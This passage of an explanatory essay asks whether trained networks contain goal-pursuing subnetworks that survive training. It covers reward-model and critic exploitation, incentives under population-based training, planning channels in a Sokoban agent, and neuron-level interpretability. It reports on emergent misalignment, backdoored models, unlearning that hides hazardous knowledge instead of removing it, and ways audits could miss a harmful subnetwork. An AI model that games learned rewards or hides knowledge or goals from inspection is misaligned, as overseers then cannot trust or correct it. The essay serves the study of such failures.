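$$\pi_1 = w_1 w_2 - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}w_1^2, \qquad \pi_2 = -\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}w_2^2$$

The second learner's number affects the first learner's profit, but the second learner's training ignores this effect. Both numbers should settle at zero, and they do if the two learners train at the same speed. When Balduzzi and colleagues made the second learner eight times slower, the first became so sensitive to noise that its number did not stay near zero. Different learning rates are much safer when all the parts share a single loss, because each part's step still points in a direction that lowers it.

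The same behaviour can occur in a program that seems to have only one objective. Programmers often use a stop-gradient instruction, which keeps a value in the calculation but prevents backpropagation from passing credit through it. With one such instruction, a single formula produces the same updates as the two learners above. Balduzzi and colleagues show that these instructions can produce any smooth pattern of updates, including patterns that don't lower any loss. A shared loss therefore doesn't necessarily protect every part of a large network that contains stop-gradients.

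In one proposed market, whatever one learner gains from trading with another, the other loses. This is similar to Baum's conservation of money, and under reasonable assumptions it keeps the learners from diverging to infinity. But stability doesn't make the learners useful, since they still don't optimise any single function. A common example of such a market is a generative adversarial network, whose designers deliberately gave opposed objectives to a network that produces images and another that tries to distinguish them from real ones.

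### Exploiting the errors of a learned judge

In reinforcement learning, the network that chooses actions (the policy) often trains alongside a second network (the critic) that forecasts future reward. A reward model serves a similar purpose but learns from people's judgements about which outputs are better. In both cases, the policy trains to raise a learned score that contains errors.

Suppose an action $a$ has a true value of $-\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, so the best choice is zero, but the critic's error adds $0.3a$ to its estimate. The policy follows the slope of that estimate and settles at 0.3, without needing to represent the critic or its error. The critic's estimate there is +0.045, but the action's true value is −0.045. The overestimate grows with the number of options. If 100 actions are all worth nothing and the critic's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate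 will typically be about 2.5.

As with overrated forecasts in Grefenstette's game, the whole policy exploits the error, and no unit gains from another's loss. If we count the policy and the critic as one system, though, the policy is a part that benefits from another part's mistake, much as R4 benefited from R6's bids. By design, the critic is trained to forecast accurately, while the policy is trained to get high scores from the critic. The critic's weights stay fixed while the policy trains. If the policy's updates could also change the critic, the easiest way to get a high score would be to make the critic rate everything highly, which would be close to what H59 did with Eurisko's records.

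Unlike a fixed reward model, a critic that keeps training can correct such errors, because the policy keeps trying the overrated actions and gets less reward than the critic predicted.

Errors in learned values can sometimes persist even with continued training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had a learner choose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting, with rewards that also depended on its own previous choice:

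| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

The learner was meant to maximise only the current reward. It should therefore always defect, since that gives 1/2 more reward whatever it did last time. But in three of five runs with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its choices, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Its estimates therefore attributed the effects of the previous action to the current one. Here too, the whole learner made the mistake, not one part of it.

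### Selection among copies

Krueger and colleagues used the same game to study population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In this game, gradient steps within a learner favour defecting, because defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. But copying favours cooperators, because a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −1/2. Learners trained by gradient steps alone almost never ended up cooperating, but with population-based training, large populations often did, particularly when copying was frequent.

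In a second test, models predicted two random numbers that vary around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. A guess above 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but reduces later error by eliminating the variation in the other number at the next step. Models trained by gradient descent alone again did not make such guesses, while those trained with population-based training often did.

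Copying led to cooperation even when it happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, and so has a higher reward now. Cooperation also appeared when they replaced the copying with an outer round of reinforcement learning that maximised reward over several steps, so copying isn't the only way to reveal the incentive.

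They then rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell almost to its level without copying, although it still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent copying. As with R4, changing who benefited removed most of the behaviour.

Rotation didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing people one type of article increased their interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. It changed them more than ordinary training did only once accuracy was above 60%.

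These results loosely fit Conjecture's prediction about selection methods, but the copying here acts on whole learners, not on subnetworks within them. In the game, a learner's policy is a single number that sets its chance of defecting. That number can't represent the future benefit of cooperating, so behaviour that looks like investing in the future doesn't require a plan. Cooperating also raised the total reward, and it counted as a failure only because the researchers wanted the learners to ignore the future.

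### How the cases fit the six conditions

| Case | Separate account? | Credit without helping the whole? | Influence over own credit? | What does credit buy? | New variants? | Does credit last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert collapse | Only balancing biases | No, except through biases | Yes, by being chosen | Use and further training | No | Biases do |
| Gradient starvation | No | No, on the training data | Yes, by reducing the shared error | Influence on the output | No | Only its effect on the weights |
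| Sparse and dense subnetworks | No | No | Yes, through their activity | Influence on the output | No | Only its effect on the weights |
| Neural auction | Yes | Yes, under faulty payment rules | Yes, through bids and actions | Higher bids, and so the right to act | No | Only in the learned bids |
| Policy with a learned critic | For the policy as a whole | Yes, where the critic is wrong | Yes, by choosing what the critic scores | Influence on future actions | New actions, but no new parts | Until something corrects the critic |
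| Population-based training | One score per learner | Yes, if "helping" means what the designers wanted | Yes, by changing later data | Survival and copies | Yes | Yes, in copied weights and a changed environment |

Expert collapse is the hardest case to classify, because the balancing biases store credit separately for each expert, as the old systems did for each rule. But a bias rises only while its expert is underused and falls once the expert is overused, so it can't give that expert a lasting advantage.

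## What has been observed inside trained networks

In Chang and colleagues' auction, the researchers knew which bidder to watch because they had built it. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance which units belong together, what they do or whether they help. So it makes sense to decide what would count as a goal-pursuing subnetwork before looking for one, and in particular for one that survived the way the old parasites did. Such a part would have to pass four tests:

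1. Researchers can separate it from the rest of the network, for instance by switching it off and finding that one ability suffers much more than others.
2. It represents an outcome, such as a box standing on a certain square, and not just the next move.
3. It steers towards that outcome in varied situations, so it finds another route when something blocks the first.
4. It persists because of its own effect on training, and against the objective of the whole network.

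A useful planner would pass the first three. R4, the losing move in Grefenstette's game, passes the first because he could have deleted it on its own, and the fourth because its strength came from the way the system assigned credit. It fails the second and third because it was a single fixed move.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what each move does. DRC has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are board-sized grids with one number for each square, so the network has 96 channels in total.

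Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square and had only 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly have worked out a plan by itself. It still did far better than a probe given the board directly. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, which means that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

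When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the decoded plans also improved, coming steadily closer to what the agent eventually did.

A network could hold this information without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether altering the plans changed what the agent did. They made 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to those for the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with patterns from random, untrained probes.

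| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their results for the agent's route varied widely between random sets. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route sometimes steers the agent away from it. The box result in the last layer is the most convincing, because the random patterns almost never worked there.

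Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network without using probes. They found 59 that directly store the future path of the agent or the boxes. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark where the targets are, eight hold the next action, and 21 showed no pattern that the researchers could name.

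To check these labels, they erased the information a group of channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute the channels' values from its latest input. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

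They could also see how the network builds a plan. Some weights start short chains of moves at the boxes and at the targets, and others extend each chain one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a chain runs into an obstacle, a negative value from the obstacle travels back along the chain and erases the last few moves, so a different route can form.

When two chains conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This looks a little like an auction, except that winning has no lasting benefit for a chain, because chains are temporary patterns of activity and the same weights produce both winners and losers. A chain could gain lasting strength, as a rule in a classifier system can, only if winning strengthened some weights at the expense of others, whether or not the agent went on to solve the level.

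### A planner that earns its keep

The DRC planner passes the first test, but path channels make up 59 of its 96 channels, so it would be more accurate to call it a network that plans than one that contains a separate planner. The design also makes separation easy, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a more standard image-processing network, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

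The plans are also directed at an outcome, since they lead to the target squares and the network builds them partly by working backwards from those squares. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the plan predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead.

DRC differs most from fixed rules like R4 on the third test. Bush and colleagues show examples of DRC forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and in levels where walls appear and disappear. Although the network in the 2025 path-channel study had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, the researchers got it to solve one of 40 by 40 by multiplying the weights that extend its plans by 1.4. In the route experiments, the agent still delivered the boxes after the researchers had blocked its preferred way. (They had also pointed it towards the alternative,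 so it didn't find that entirely by itself.)

Nothing suggests that the planner passes the fourth test. Removing a parasite should leave the results unchanged or improve them, but erasing these plans made them much worse. Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The plans became readable at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels when given extra computing time. Ordinary credit assignment explains this well enough, because a network that plans better earns more reward.

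At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in circles. The 2024 study found that it does this to get more computation before committing to a move, and that training encourages the habit. If each step loses one hundredth of the reward for solving a level, three steps of pacing increase the expected total reward when they raise the chance of solving the level by more than three percentage points. An observer who saw only the wasted steps might suspect that some part of the network was working against the rest, so it matters that the fourth test is based on the behaviour's effect on the objective rather than its appearance.

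### Can anyone cut a part out of a language model?

The first test is harder to apply to a language model, which has no board to organise its memory. For years, many researchers believed that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts because the network has more concepts to store than neurons, an idea called superposition. If that is right, switching off a suspicious group of neurons will also damage unrelated abilities. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's activity using many more features than the first has neurons, with only a few features active at a time. But the boundaries of a part identified this way may come from the second network, which is a problem for the first test.

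Several groups challenged this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata now thinks detects V shapes.

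Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as the neuron expanding to detect something related, though a stricter reader could count two meanings.

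Much of the disagreement is about such definitions. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about two percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from how one counts. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures in the widely quoted rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

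Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this argument by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron fires on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. This measure suits the first test better, because switching off a neuron removes what it adds.

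In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Word-by-word predictions of the neuron's activity could repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

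Analyzing a language model neuron by neuron is more reasonable than it seemed a few years ago, but a goal-pursuing subnetwork would consist of many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. Nanda also objects, as the Hindustan Times reports, that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that is part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

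In the Sokoban network, the label "a box here will move right" is completely accurate, but it doesn't show where the box will end up. Finding the destination requires reading many channels across the whole board and knowing how they feed into one another. A catalogue of single neurons could therefore be correct in every entry and still not show whether the model contains a planner.

### Neurons behind broad misbehaviour

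Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on subjects that the training didn't cover, which is called emergent misalignment. It's an obvious place to look for a part of the network with bad aims, since one small change appears to switch on many kinds of misbehaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour by comparing every neuron in models of this kind with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They also examined models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, and adding a neuron's output pattern to a model's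 activity changed the model's behaviour about as well as established methods.

This evidence partly meets the first test. Researchers can identify particular neurons and use them, but a set of neurons can influence a behaviour without being a self-contained part of the network.

The second test is harder to meet. Each of these neurons adds a fixed pattern to the model's running state, in proportion to how active the neuron is. The pattern can make malicious text more likely, and the neuron may well represent something like a malicious speaker. But representing a kind of speaker is different from representing an outcome, and a model could write in a villain's voice on every subject without any part of it pursuing an outcome.

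Researchers call such a pattern a steering vector, which can mislead on the third test because it is the researcher who does the steering. To pass the test, the part itself must correct course when something gets in its way. Misbehaviour on many subjects doesn't show this, since a constant push towards malice would have the same effect. It would be stronger evidence if someone blocked one way of reaching a particular harmful result and the same neurons then led the model to that result another way.

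These neurons also give no support on the fourth test. The fine-tuning examples contain the bad behaviour, so neurons that promote it lower the loss. The misbehaviour elsewhere is a side effect that the training data neither reward nor penalise, much as relying on the colour of digits did not hurt the earlier network's performance until the test reversed the colours. If the neurons already had these functions, it is probably because predicting human writing requires a model to represent unpleasant people.

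Another result in the same article comes closer to the fourth test. Unlearning methods train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, apparently through something like a backdoor, so it survives training meant to destroy it. But unlearning methods penalise signs of the knowledge, such as correct answers or, in some methods, the model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. Once those signs are gone, the hidden knowledge, like a silent unit, no longer raises the loss. Little or no gradient then pushes against it, which is probably enough to explain why it stays. The training created the hiding mechanism because hiding was an easy way to score well, and nothing indicates that the knowledge contributed to its own protection.

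| Part | Separable? | Represents an outcome? | Steers towards it? | Persists through its own effect on training, against the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4, in the classifier system | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Planner in the Sokoban network | Yes, but it is most of the network | Yes | Yes | No, it improves the results |
| Neurons behind emergent misalignment | Partly | Not shown | Not shown | No, they lower the fine-tuning loss |
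| Knowledge hidden by unlearning | Partly | No | No | It persists, but probably for lack of a gradient |

### Why the fourth test is still open

The Sokoban teams studied whether a network plans, and the neuron researchers studied whether its units are readable and useful. Neither question requires following a harmful part through training to find out why it survives, so the lack of findings on the fourth test isn't a negative result.

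A study of this could follow Grefenstette's approach of changing the payment rule while keeping the game the same. Researchers would first need to find a part whose removal, along with its likely backups, lowers the loss. They could then continue training and measure how quickly the part shrinks, compared with a control group of units that does equal harm and has weights of similar size. If the part lasted much longer than the control group, they could rerun the training from the same saved copy and compute the updates as if the part's activity were always at its average, without changing the network's answers. A part that had survived by influencing its own credit should then lose its advantage. A part that had survived because it was also useful, like the unit that helped with farmhouses and hurt with bungalows, would be ruled out at the first step because removing it would raise the loss.

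Small networks provide a little indirect evidence. In the 2025 Sokoban study, erasing the memory of either large group of channels made the network perform worse, so neither group was harmful overall. A helpful group could still contain a smaller harmful part, and even in a network this small, 21 channels, more than a fifth of the total, have no label.

Existing inspections of language models would easily miss a goal-pursuing subnetwork. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. If 100 of them formed such a subnetwork, a random sample of 500 neurons would have only about a 15% chance of including even one, and that neuron's description might look ordinary. Measurements of average loss can miss the subnetwork too. If a model's average loss is 2, the 2.9% increase in Tigges and colleagues' experiment is 0.058. A subnetwork that acts on one word in a thousand, and adds 5 to the loss when it does, would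 raise the average by only 0.005. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as suggesting that a large fraction of what is in a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata's results make that less likely for single neurons, but nobody has a comparable audit of the groups they form.
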